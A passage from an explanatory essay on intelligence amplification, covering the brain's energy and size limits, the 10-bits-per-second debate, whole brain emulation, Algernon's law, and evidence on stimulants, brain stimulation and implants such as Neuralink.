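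These limits don't rule out a larger brain, but doubling a brain's width should yield less than eight times the useful processing, because communication would be slower, each neuron would have fewer long connections, or there would be less room for everything else.

### Energy and heat

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, out of roughly 100 for the whole body at rest. If three-quarters of the brain's power goes to signalling, making every neuron fire ten times as often would raise its needs to 155 watts, more than the entire resting body uses now. Its blood supply, which brings fuel and carries away heat, would have to rise from about three-quarters of a litre a minute to nearly six litres, more than the heart normally pumps at rest.

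Making the brain smaller would shorten its wires but make its heat harder to remove. A brain half as wide that still used 20 watts would have to shed the same heat through a quarter of the surface area.

Yudkowsky has compared this energy use with what physics requires. By Landauer's principle, a device that irreversibly erases one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about 10 degrees below body temperature, this comes to

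1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Dividing 20 joules a second by this amount gives about 7 × 10^21 irreversible bit operations a second. The brain has around 10^14 synapses. If each handles one to ten signals a second, that makes 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, and the physical limit would allow at least 7 million bit operations for each. If one event is equivalent to only a few bit operations, the limit would allow the same thinking on roughly a millionth of the power, or about a million times as much thinking on 20 watts.

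Measurements also show that neurons use far more energy per bit than the minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites about 5 × 10^−14 joules for each bit of visual information in blowflies, some 17 million times Landauer's limit. Energy use per bit varies a great deal between types of neuron, so this is at best a rough guide to the human brain.

Those who think the brain is close to the practical limit object that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard. A bit stored with so little energy would flip at random too often to be useful, so a reliable machine has to use many times more. A synapse also multiplies a signal by a stored strength, and a digital circuit may need thousands of bit operations to multiply two numbers. Moving information along wires uses energy too, and in a machine with very small parts this can exceed the energy used by the operations themselves. They conclude that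 an irreversible computer with the brain's size and power consumption could not do very much better.

Critics answer that the brain may be efficient only under constraints that engineers don't share. It has to grow from cells, using common materials and the energy in food, whereas a data centre can draw megawatts and pump coolant past its chips. To outperform the brain, a machine needs to escape only one of the constraints that actually limit the brain. Even if the defenders are right about efficiency, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about what minds in general could do. Neither side's argument helps much with improving a living brain, because nobody knows how to rebuild its synapses to use less energy.

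### The skull and the birth canal

A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Most of its growth comes after birth, while the plates of the skull are still separate and can move apart. The mother's pelvis therefore limits adult brain size only indirectly, by limiting brain size at birth. The brain could reach a larger adult size by growing faster or for longer during childhood, though that might mean a longer period of dependence.

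The limit that birth sets on head size has also weakened. About one baby in five worldwide is now born by Caesarean section, so its head doesn't have to pass through the pelvis. Hospitals could in principle deliver larger-headed babies this way routinely, although the mother would still have to supply the energy to grow them.

An adult's skull can't expand. When a brain swells after an injury, the pressure can kill, and surgeons sometimes remove a piece of bone to make room. Adding a lot of brain tissue would therefore be much easier in childhood, while the skull is still growing. A larger skull would provide the space, but signals would still take longer to travel along the longer nerve fibers inside it.

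### Knowledge that stays in one head

Brains don't seem to be short of storage. Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by an estimated 5 bits for the strength of each one, which gives an upper limit of 5 × 10^14 bits. They estimate that the most a person could learn, taking in 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping, is about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. On these figures, the synapses could hold more than ten thousand times that much, though much of the capacity may go to waste because of how brains store things.

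The harder limit is that nobody can copy what a brain has learned. A pianist's skill is spread over a vast number of synapses, and no other person's brain has a matching set to copy it into. Jiang adds that a copied pattern of activity would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscle control and earlier experience. So each new pianist has to practise for years, and the skill is lost when the pianist dies.

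Editing the brain is just as difficult. Yudkowsky observes that people gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers but could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms.

### Do people run at 10 bits a second?

The learning rate in that calculation comes from Zheng and Meister's most disputed claim, that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a task and how quickly the person chooses among them. An expert typist hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard a finger strikes the key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

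Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving offers a way to check whether slow fingers limit the measured rate of human information processing, because solvers study the cube before they start turning it. A champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65, so the champion took in about 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second.

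| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figure of 10 bits a second is a round number, but even the highest rates of behaviour are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. That ratio depends on where one measures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million bits a second for the signals that leave the eye, which reduces the ratio to about a million.

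The main objection is that the estimate ignores most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Robots give a rough sense of scale. *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load* estimates that one walking robot's controller processes 64,000 bits a second, though this is well above the minimum that walking requires in the paper's models.

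Meister replied, as Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no proven case of someone learning or responding that way. Catching oneself after a trip seems a plausible example, but to measure its processing rate, researchers would have to decide which small differences in movement matter for staying upright. Sauerbrei accepted that the argument holds for conscious tasks, which matter most for intelligence amplification.

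The rate at which people process information may also not be constant. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, pointed out that earlier evidence for a fixed rate came from simple choices, such as which button to press. They studied tasks in which people's movements continuously follow what they see, and separated the predictable part of the information from the surprises people had to correct for. People processed surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder. They may therefore work well below their limit on easy tasks, which makes it harder to tell whether a measured rate reflects their limit or their effort.

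The measure also leaves out the quality of thought. A chess player with 30 legal moves makes a choice worth about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes therefore produces less than 0.03 bits a second, while a beginner who moves after five seconds produces about 1, despite playing far worse moves. A more intelligent person might make much better use of the same 10 bits a second, so the limit on this rate does not cap intelligence.

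People can follow only one line of thought at a time, and the reason is still unclear. Zheng and Meister don't think a shortage of neurons explains it. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as about 5,000 flies, yet chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body, which can go in only one direction at a time, and that thinking kept this restriction, but they acknowledge that nobody has found the mechanism. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never overcome the limit.

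If the restriction comes from the brain's inborn organisation, a brain with more neurons but the same organisation would still think about one thing at a time.

### Physics, cells and ancestral conditions

Bostrom compared digital minds with biological ones partly to show how far minds could surpass the human level. *Superintelligence 5* lists the hardware and software advantages he found. In hardware, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A digital mind can also add components without fitting them into a skull, and its parts could be more reliable, last longer and have better memory.

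Digital minds would have software advantages even if their hardware were no faster. They would be easy to edit and duplicate, some designs could share memories, and copies could have the same goals. They could also have specialised modules for new kinds of work. People see effortlessly because much of the brain is built for vision, but they have to write computer programs by slow general reasoning. A digital mind might have a module that handled programming as fluently as our brains handle sight.

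Neurons are slow for reasons that have little to do with physical limits. Light would cross a 14-centimetre brain in about half a nanosecond, 40 million times faster than the axon in the earlier example. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster, though, because one spike can reach thousands of synapses at once, while one tick of a processor's clock completes only a small step of a calculation.

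Brains and computers are both limited by the speed of light, by Landauer's minimum, and by geometry, which makes wires longer and heat harder to remove as a dense machine grows. The brain's slow spikes, slow axons, random channels and dependence on blood come from using cells, as does the inability to copy what it has learned. No known treatment removes any of these cellular limits from a living brain.

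Other limits come from conditions our ancestors faced and many people no longer do. Food was often scarce, but the brain uses only 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories a day, so most people in rich countries could feed a second brain's worth of tissue with one small extra meal. Where surgery is safe, caesareans mean that the birth canal no longer has to limit the size of a baby's head. We may also be restricted to one line of thought at a time because of how our ancestors lived, but that restriction remains.

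The limits that have weakened are therefore mostly limits on brain size. Biological amplification can take advantage of that, but it can't make thought a thousand times faster or transfer what one person has learned directly to another.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would keep a brain's software and replace its cells. In the usual plan, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and synapse. A computer then runs a model of the whole circuit. If the model is detailed enough, it should have the original person's memories, skills, inborn algorithms, and flaws in reasoning.

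The emulation could run faster than the original if the computer allowed it, and its owners could make as many copies as their machines could run. It could have large effects without being any cleverer than the original. Hanson modelled an economy that could turn computers into human-equivalent workers, and Yudkowsky reports that the modelled economy doubled in size within months. Researchers could also use emulations for experiments that are impossible with fossils or living animals, such as changing the speed of a mind without changing its wiring, or adding neurons while keeping the same learning rules.

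Researchers have scanned small brains and fragments of large ones. In 2024 an international group published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Another team used that wiring to build a simple computer model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar or grooms itself. In the same year, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the data took up 1,400 terabytes. A human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres, so scanning it all at that resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes.

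A wiring map alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. But the images didn't show how strongly each connection acted or how chemicals released in the worm's body changed the behaviour of its neurons, so people who tried to simulate the worm had to measure these things separately or guess. Emulating a person would require the same information, specific to that person, for a brain with nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

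The computing power required depends on how much of this detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in a 2008 roadmap that a real-time model of the brain's spikes would need about 10^18 operations a second, while a model of the electrical currents within each neuron would need about 10^22. The American supercomputer El Capitan passed the lower figure in 2024, using about 30 megawatts, or 1.5 million times the power a brain uses. Computing power may therefore be a smaller obstacle than scanning and measurement, unless the finer detail is essential. Nobody has yet emulated a whole mammal brain.

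## Why has evolution not already made brains better?

If a small change to the body could make people much more intelligent, a mutation with the same effect should have appeared among our ancestors, and its carriers should have left more descendants than their neighbours. Since people don't have the change, it probably has some hidden drawback. Yudkowsky stated this as a rule in 1996: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The rule is called Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse brilliant, but it then loses everything it gained.

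The inference depends on three uncertain assumptions: that greater intelligence would have helped our ancestors reproduce, that the right mutation turned up, and that selection had time to spread it.

Geneticists often estimate that our ancestors numbered only about 10,000 breeding adults for long periods. Each child has around 70 new mutations, so any particular change to one of the genome's three billion letters would have turned up about once in 13,000 generations, or 320,000 years. Even then, a mutation that improved its carrier's reproduction by 1 per cent had only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, because most new mutations die out by chance while they are rare. Selection could therefore easily have missed an improvement that depended on one exact letter, but is much less likely to have missed one that many different mutations could produce, such as making more or less of some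 brain chemical. Most proposed drugs make changes of this second kind.

Greater intelligence may not always have helped. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quick ones. It also describes fruit flies bred for better learning, which had shorter lives and competed poorly as larvae. These results support the idea that better learning has hidden drawbacks, but they also mean that we can't assume selection was still favouring cleverer humans.

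Yudkowsky described the brain as both in evolutionary flux and at a local optimum, where any small change makes things worse. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because, if the main algorithms of human thought are recent, as he believed, selection has had little time to refine them. His statement that the major mutations seem to have happened already is a guess.

Yudkowsky never meant Algernon's law to be absolute. He compared it to Murphy's law, which is useful to engineers even though things don't always go wrong. In the mailing-list post *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1997) listed the kinds of drawback an enhancement might have. It might make a person lose interest in having children, run into a biological limit such as the brain's energy supply, or improve one mental ability at the expense of another. He thought this last trade-off mattered most.

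### Ways round the law

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, put a similar idea as a question, the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if a proposed change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They gave three kinds of good answer, which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) refined in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

Conditions may have changed so that a trait that would have done our ancestors more harm than good is now worth having. Food is more plentiful, for example, and different abilities are useful. Hunter-gatherers needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, but they didn't need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematics or reading, because there has been little selection for those skills in particular.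 Such changes might also worsen our sense of smell or direction.

People may also want something that selection doesn't favour. Many people value contraceptives, for example, but selection wouldn't favour an ability to switch off our own fertility. Yudkowsky gave the example of boredom, which may have stopped an ancestor from wasting a season on a pointless task. A mathematician who wants to spend ten years on one problem might be glad to have less of it, though Yudkowsky warned that boredom might also stimulate some useful ability.

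Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the change. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton, for example. Other improvements need several changes at once, each harmful by itself, and natural selection can't plan ahead as an engineer can. A smaller appendix, for instance, gets infected more easily, so selection may have had no way to eliminate the appendix by shrinking it gradually.

Other improvements may simply be unfinished. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. (They call the mutation recessive, but the figure fits one that helps in a single copy. If it helped only people with two copies, it would need about ten million generations.)

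### Testing a memory pill

Suppose a company offers a pill that improves long-term memory. Bostrom and colleagues would ask why our bodies don't already make a chemical that does the same. If the reason is that better memory burns more energy, a well-fed customer has little to worry about. If the only plausible reason is a side effect that would harm us as much as it harmed our ancestors, we should expect the pill to backfire. If several reasons seem plausible, the customer has to weigh them or wait for more evidence.

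If nobody can explain why evolution hasn't already made a particular improvement to the brain, caution is warranted because the change may have a drawback that nobody has looked for. For example, researchers engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories, but the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild.

A pill that passes this test may still fail for ordinary medical reasons, and good clinical trials are better evidence than any evolutionary explanation. Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the method assumes evolution has made organisms close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution only makes the test stricter, so we can be more confident in anything that passes. Their reply holds if the explanation for why we lack the trait is correct. But explanations based on ancestral life are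 easy to invent and hard to check, and a mistaken one could make a harmful pill look safe.

### Trade-offs between mental abilities

More of a mental ability isn't always better, even for the task it serves. Suppose a berry bush yields 10 berries in the first minute of picking, 5 in the second, and half as many again each minute after that, and the next bush is a five-minute walk away. Someone who leaves each bush after three minutes collects about 2.2 berries a minute, including the walk. Someone who leaves after one minute collects 1.7, and someone who stays for six collects 1.8. A drug that doubled a picker's persistence from three minutes to six would reduce the harvest by nearly a fifth, though it would help someone who had been leaving after one. Reading and research involve similar decisions about when to give up, so a drug that improves focus may help distractible people and hinder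 those whose focus is already about right.

Memory can also be too good. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky found faces hard to recognise because he remembered every changing expression, whereas other people pick out a few features that stay the same. Forgetting details may help us generalise, though one case can't establish this, and Shereshevsky's perception was unusual in other ways.

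People with a large working memory seem to be good at ignoring things. Conway, Cowan and Bunting (2001) played people two streams of speech and told them to ignore one. Among those with the smallest working memories, 65 per cent noticed their own name in the ignored stream, compared with 20 per cent of those with the largest. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* describes evidence that enhancing drugs involve similar trade-offs, between long-term and working memory and between stable and flexible memories.

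Yudkowsky argues that taking resources from one ability to improve another usually does more harm than good. He imagines two abilities that each use a million neurons to search through possibilities. One considers four options at every step and looks ten steps ahead. Giving it all of the other's neurons would let it look only half a step further, and the other ability would be lost.

Whether it is worth trading one ability for another depends on how much each matters. Suppose a treatment raises one ability from 70 to 87 and lowers another from 70 to 50. If both matter equally, the total falls from 140 to 137. If the first matters three times as much, the total rises from 280 to 311. A hunter-gatherer had to be competent at most things, but a modern economy can employ specialists with serious weaknesses. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky proposed creating such specialists by stimulating emotional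 centres in children's brains, an idea with little evidence behind it and obvious ethical problems.

Sometimes a genetic change benefits one person and harms another. *Genomic trade-offs* discusses the hypothesis that some of the genetic changes that improved the human brain also cause autism and schizophrenia. It compares these changes to the sickle-cell variant, which protects people with one copy against malaria but causes a serious disease in people with two. If the hypothesis is right, pushing the same changes further could increase illness as well as ability.

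### Which enhancements does the law rule out?

A newborn's brain accounts for about 60 per cent of its metabolism, so extra brain growth would once have been dangerous whenever food was short. Plentiful food and caesareans have weakened the limits on brain size, so the law doesn't rule out a treatment that makes the brain grow slightly more before birth or for longer afterwards. The studies of human brain volume suggest a gain of only a few IQ points, and the law gives no reason to expect more.

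Extra energy might improve cognition without making the brain bigger. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested mice from lines bred for a high resting metabolism. These mice had bigger guts than mice from other lines but not bigger brains, and they still did better on cognitive tasks. A well-fed person could burn more energy, though the experiment doesn't show whether this would have the same effect in humans.

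How strongly the law counts against a stimulant depends on what the drug does. A drug that shifts attention from the surroundings to the page is consistent with the law, because office work rewards a different balance of attention from hunting. There is more reason to worry about a drug that replaces sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. Only trials can show how much healthy adults gain from either kind of drug.

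The law also doesn't rule out repairing rare harmful mutations. Selection is already removing them, but new ones keep appearing. Suppose mutations damage one in every 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and each damaged copy reduces its carrier's reproduction by 1 per cent. Damaged copies will then level off at about one in 1,000, which is the mutation rate divided by the reduction in reproduction. Repairing them would continue what selection is already doing, so there's no need to suspect that the mutations have a hidden benefit.

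Several members of one British family were losing their sight and also did unusually well on cognitive tests, which seemed to illustrate the law. Researchers attributed both to a mutation in a gene called RIMS1. But Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*, traced the eye disease to a mutation in a different gene, PROM1, which the affected relatives had also inherited. The RIMS1 mutation therefore no longer appears to harm sight, but it may still improve thinking. Researchers could test carriers from other families, since on the paper's highest estimate about one European in 4,000 has the mutation, or nearly 200,000 people.

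Implants made of metal and silicon may be exempt because no animal can grow one, but Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must also have had no other way to produce the same effect. A chip that does very fast arithmetic or communicates by radio probably qualifies. An electrode that makes part of the frontal cortex more active does not, since a change in brain chemistry could do that too. Yudkowsky published his law partly because he feared that some enthusiast would put a wire in his own frontal cortex and expect to become a superman. He mentions an experiment in which inducing currents there made performance worse.

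### Correcting a deficiency and raising the ceiling

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers iodine supplements as a counterexample. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which guide brain growth before birth, but no organism can make iodine because it is a chemical element. Iodine supplements show that a simple treatment can greatly improve some people's intelligence. But they do so by correcting a deficiency, whereas Bostrom and colleagues define an enhancement as something that takes an ability beyond its normal healthy range.

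Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2013), in *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, estimated that iodine-deficient children score 6.9 to 10.2 IQ points lower than others, depending on the type of study. The highest figure comes from two randomised trials in severely deficient areas, which together included only about 150 children. An older estimate of 13.5 points relied mostly on comparing villages, which may also have differed in wealth and schooling. Timing also appears to matter. In one study from Ecuador, children whose mothers received iodine before conceiving scored 11 points higher than untreated children, but the difference was less than 3 points when treatment began in the fourth to seventh month of pregnancy.

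The benefit of correcting iodine deficiency seems to shrink as the deficiency gets milder. *Iodine*, a review for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations, finds no clear evidence that supplements in pregnancy help children's development in regions with mild to moderate deficiency. *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) linked too little iodine to cognitive scores about 0.22 SDs lower, or roughly 3 IQ points. In its fitted curve, children did best when their mothers consumed 150 to 300 micrograms a day, and no better above that. The bend in the curve could be due to chance, but too much iodine can disturb the thyroid, so there's little reason to expect larger doses to keep helping. Much of this gain has probably been made already, since about 88 per cent of the world's population has access to iodised salt (*Update on the Risk Factors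 for Thyroid Dysfunction in Pregnancy*).

Other deficiencies follow the same pattern. In 2013, Low and colleagues combined trials of iron supplements and found a gain of about 4.5 IQ points in anaemic schoolchildren. In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, the body can't properly break down an amino acid in protein, and most untreated children become severely disabled. A special diet from the first weeks of life usually keeps their intelligence in the normal range, but it doesn't help people without the disorder.

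Correcting deficiencies can raise a population's average intelligence considerably, but it is unlikely to produce strong amplification, because the most capable people alive have mostly had enough iodine and iron. Repairing harmful mutations is also a way of correcting small faults, but everyone carries some of these mutations, so repairing all of them might produce a person more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

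### How much weight can the law bear?

*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that people with greater cognitive ability tend to be healthier, live longer and have more resources. If intelligence always had biological drawbacks, we might expect clever people to be less healthy. Wealth and education may explain part of the correlation, and harmful mutations could reduce both health and intelligence. The correlation still suggests that modest gains within the human range needn't have serious biological drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the same is true far beyond that range.

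Until trials show otherwise, the law is a good reason to doubt a pill that promises a large, general rise in intelligence with no known drawbacks, if it works through a chemical change that many mutations could have produced. The law is weak evidence against treatments that depend on surgery, new materials or plentiful food, or against a combination of many small genetic changes that selection has barely begun to assemble.

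The law could also easily become impossible to refute. If merely having fewer children counts as the hidden drawback, almost any successful enhancement could be said to fit the law. The law is most useful for getting the inventor of an enhancement to name a specific drawback, such as the Doogie mice's extra sensitivity to pain, and then look for it.

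## Can an adult brain be upgraded?

By adulthood the skull has stopped growing and most of the brain's long-distance wiring is in place, so an adult brain has less room for improvement than a child's. But an adult can consent to an experiment, and researchers can see the result in hours or months instead of waiting for a baby to grow up. Researchers have tried four physical methods in people: drugs, currents and magnetic pulses from outside the head, implanted electrodes, and transplanted cells.

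Doctors developed nearly all of these techniques to treat illness or injury, which makes the results easy to misread. A device that lets a paralysed person use a computer again restores a lost function, whereas strong amplification would have to take a healthy person beyond the normal human range.

### Stimulant drugs

Most people who try to think better with prescription drugs use one of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, blocks the removal of dopamine only weakly, and researchers understand the rest of its action less well. All three drugs change how strongly existing circuits respond, without adding neurons or connections.

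Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in people who weren't short of sleep. The gains below are in standard deviations.

| Drug | Overall gain | Largest gains on particular abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42 |
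| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating the contents of memory 0.28 |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

A gain of 0.21 SDs would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. That may be an overestimate, because another 22 papers lacked the necessary figures and their authors didn't supply them. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support users' high opinion of these drugs.

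Laboratory tests of memory and attention are also simpler than most of the work people take stimulants for. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task, the knapsack problem. The player sees a set of objects, each with a weight and a value, and must pick the most valuable selection the knapsack can carry. Suppose it holds 10 kilograms, and the objects are a 6-kilogram camera worth 12 and two 5-kilogram lamps worth 9 each. The obvious method is to start with the object that gives the most value per kilogram, which is the camera, but then neither lamp fits. Taking both lamps instead gives a total of 18. With a dozen objects there are over 4,000 possible selections, so a player needs a system.

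Forty people aged 18 to 35 tried eight of these problems, twice each, on four days at least a week apart. Each day they took one of the three stimulants or a placebo, without knowing which. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more objects in or out of the knapsack. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. The drugs didn't significantly change how often people found the best answer, which was about half the time, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Each move added less value than with the placebo, and the first full knapsack people tried had less in common with the best one.

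People who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on a stimulant, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.43 for methylphenidate. Random day-to-day variation would have pushed the correlation towards zero, not below it. The experiment was small, and it tested single doses at the high end of the medical range, so its results may not apply to people who regularly take low doses. But it suggests that stimulants can make people work harder but less systematically.

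Extra effort sometimes helps. In a 2017 trial, Franke and colleagues gave methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo to 39 chess players, who then played 15-minute games against a computer. All three drugs made the players think for longer, so they lost more games on time, and their overall results did not improve. When games lost on time were excluded, methylphenidate and modafinil improved the players' scores. A drug that makes people think for longer may therefore help those who have plenty of time and already have a good method.

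*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, adds that modafinil and methylphenidate seem to help low performers more than high performers. That could make the drugs useful for treating attention problems, but it makes them poorly suited to strong amplification, which has to improve the people who are already best.

### Currents and pulses through the skull

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a battery passes one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, typically for 20 minutes. The current slightly changes the voltage across neurons' membranes, which makes them a little more or less likely to fire in response to other signals, but it is too weak to make them fire by itself. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil beside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces enough current in the cortex below to make neurons fire. A long series of pulses can leave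 that patch of cortex more or less excitable for some time.

Neither method can target particular neurons, and with tDCS much of the current never reaches the brain. Vöröslakos and colleagues measured this in human cadavers in 2018 and found that the scalp and skull diverted about three-quarters of it.

De Boer and colleagues reviewed both methods in 2021, combining 63 studies of 1,537 healthy people who received stimulation over the front of the brain. Stimulation meant to excite the cortex slightly improved performance on two tests of the ability to hold back a response. It had no effect on working memory or on switching between tasks, and the results for planning were inconclusive. A 2015 review by Horvath and colleagues found no reliable cognitive effect from single sessions of tDCS.

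The most favourable recent results come from alternating current, which researchers tune to the frequency of a brain rhythm. In 2023, Grover and colleagues combined 102 studies of it, covering 2,893 people, and reported modest to moderate improvements in several abilities, including working memory and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The participants included older people and psychiatric patients as well as healthy young adults, so some of the improvement was repair of impaired abilities. Small studies are also easier to publish when their results are positive, and a review can only partly correct for that.

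Stimulation that helps one ability may harm another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned a new set of number symbols. Electrical stimulation of one brain area helped them learn but made the new knowledge less automatic, while stimulating another area did the opposite. Under Yudkowsky's law, we would expect that kind of trade-off from a method that only turns existing circuits up or down.

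### Reading the brain with implants

An implanted electrode can detect individual neurons within about a tenth of a millimetre, because each neuron changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid when it fires. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, places 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex, and a wireless unit fills the hole. The participant then watches a cursor move and imagines moving a hand with it, while a computer records which neurons fire for each direction. The computer uses these examples to fit a *decoder*, a formula that converts firing patterns into cursor movements.

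Researchers measure performance by asking the participant to click on one lit square after another in a grid. With *N* squares, the rate is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds.

Brain implants let people control a cursor, and researchers measure their speed in bits per second. Someone who averages one net correct click a second on a grid of 900 squares scores 9.8. In 2017, the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by matching ten letters to ten imagined fingers,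 which is slower than many people type by hand.

The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, set a record with most of his implant not working. Several threads slipped out of his brain within weeks of the operation in 2024, and Musk later said that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working, or roughly 100 to 150. The company restored his control of the cursor by changing the decoder. The new software evidently compensated for the loss of most electrodes, and about a hundred seem to be enough to control a cursor. In the second participant, about 39 per cent of the electrodes worked.

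Decoding speech requires more detailed brain recordings. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported that 256 electrodes let a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, communicate at about 32 words a minute. The computer got 97.5 per cent of the words right. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, began a trial with a 68-year-old woman who has a related disease. According to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, over 400 electrodes record the signals for individual sounds, and a language model assembles them into words and sentences. The device can also pick up some words that she only imagines saying. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

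| Company | Position of the electrodes | Electrodes | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 participants; cursor, typing, robotic arm, speech |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | Over 400 | First participant in a trial of up to 10; speech |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the cortex | 1,024 per sheet | Temporary recordings, once with four sheets |
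| Synchron | In a vein beside the cortex | 16 in the first version | 10 people; messages, browsing, shopping |

Synchron's device can be implanted without opening the skull. A surgeon threads a mesh tube up from a vein in the neck until it lies beside the motor cortex. This placement weakens the signal because the electrodes sit further from the neurons. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company paused trials of the device's second version in November because of a faulty cable, though it had found no safety problem.

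None of these devices is yet an ordinary medical product. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS. This is the large kind of trial that a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this isn't approval of the implant. Neuralink says it has seen no serious harm from the device. But Tu (2026) points out in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that studies of implants have few participants, some of whom appear in more than one study, and that follow-up is incomplete. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person who can already use a mouse has much less reason to.

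### Could a better implant beat a hand?

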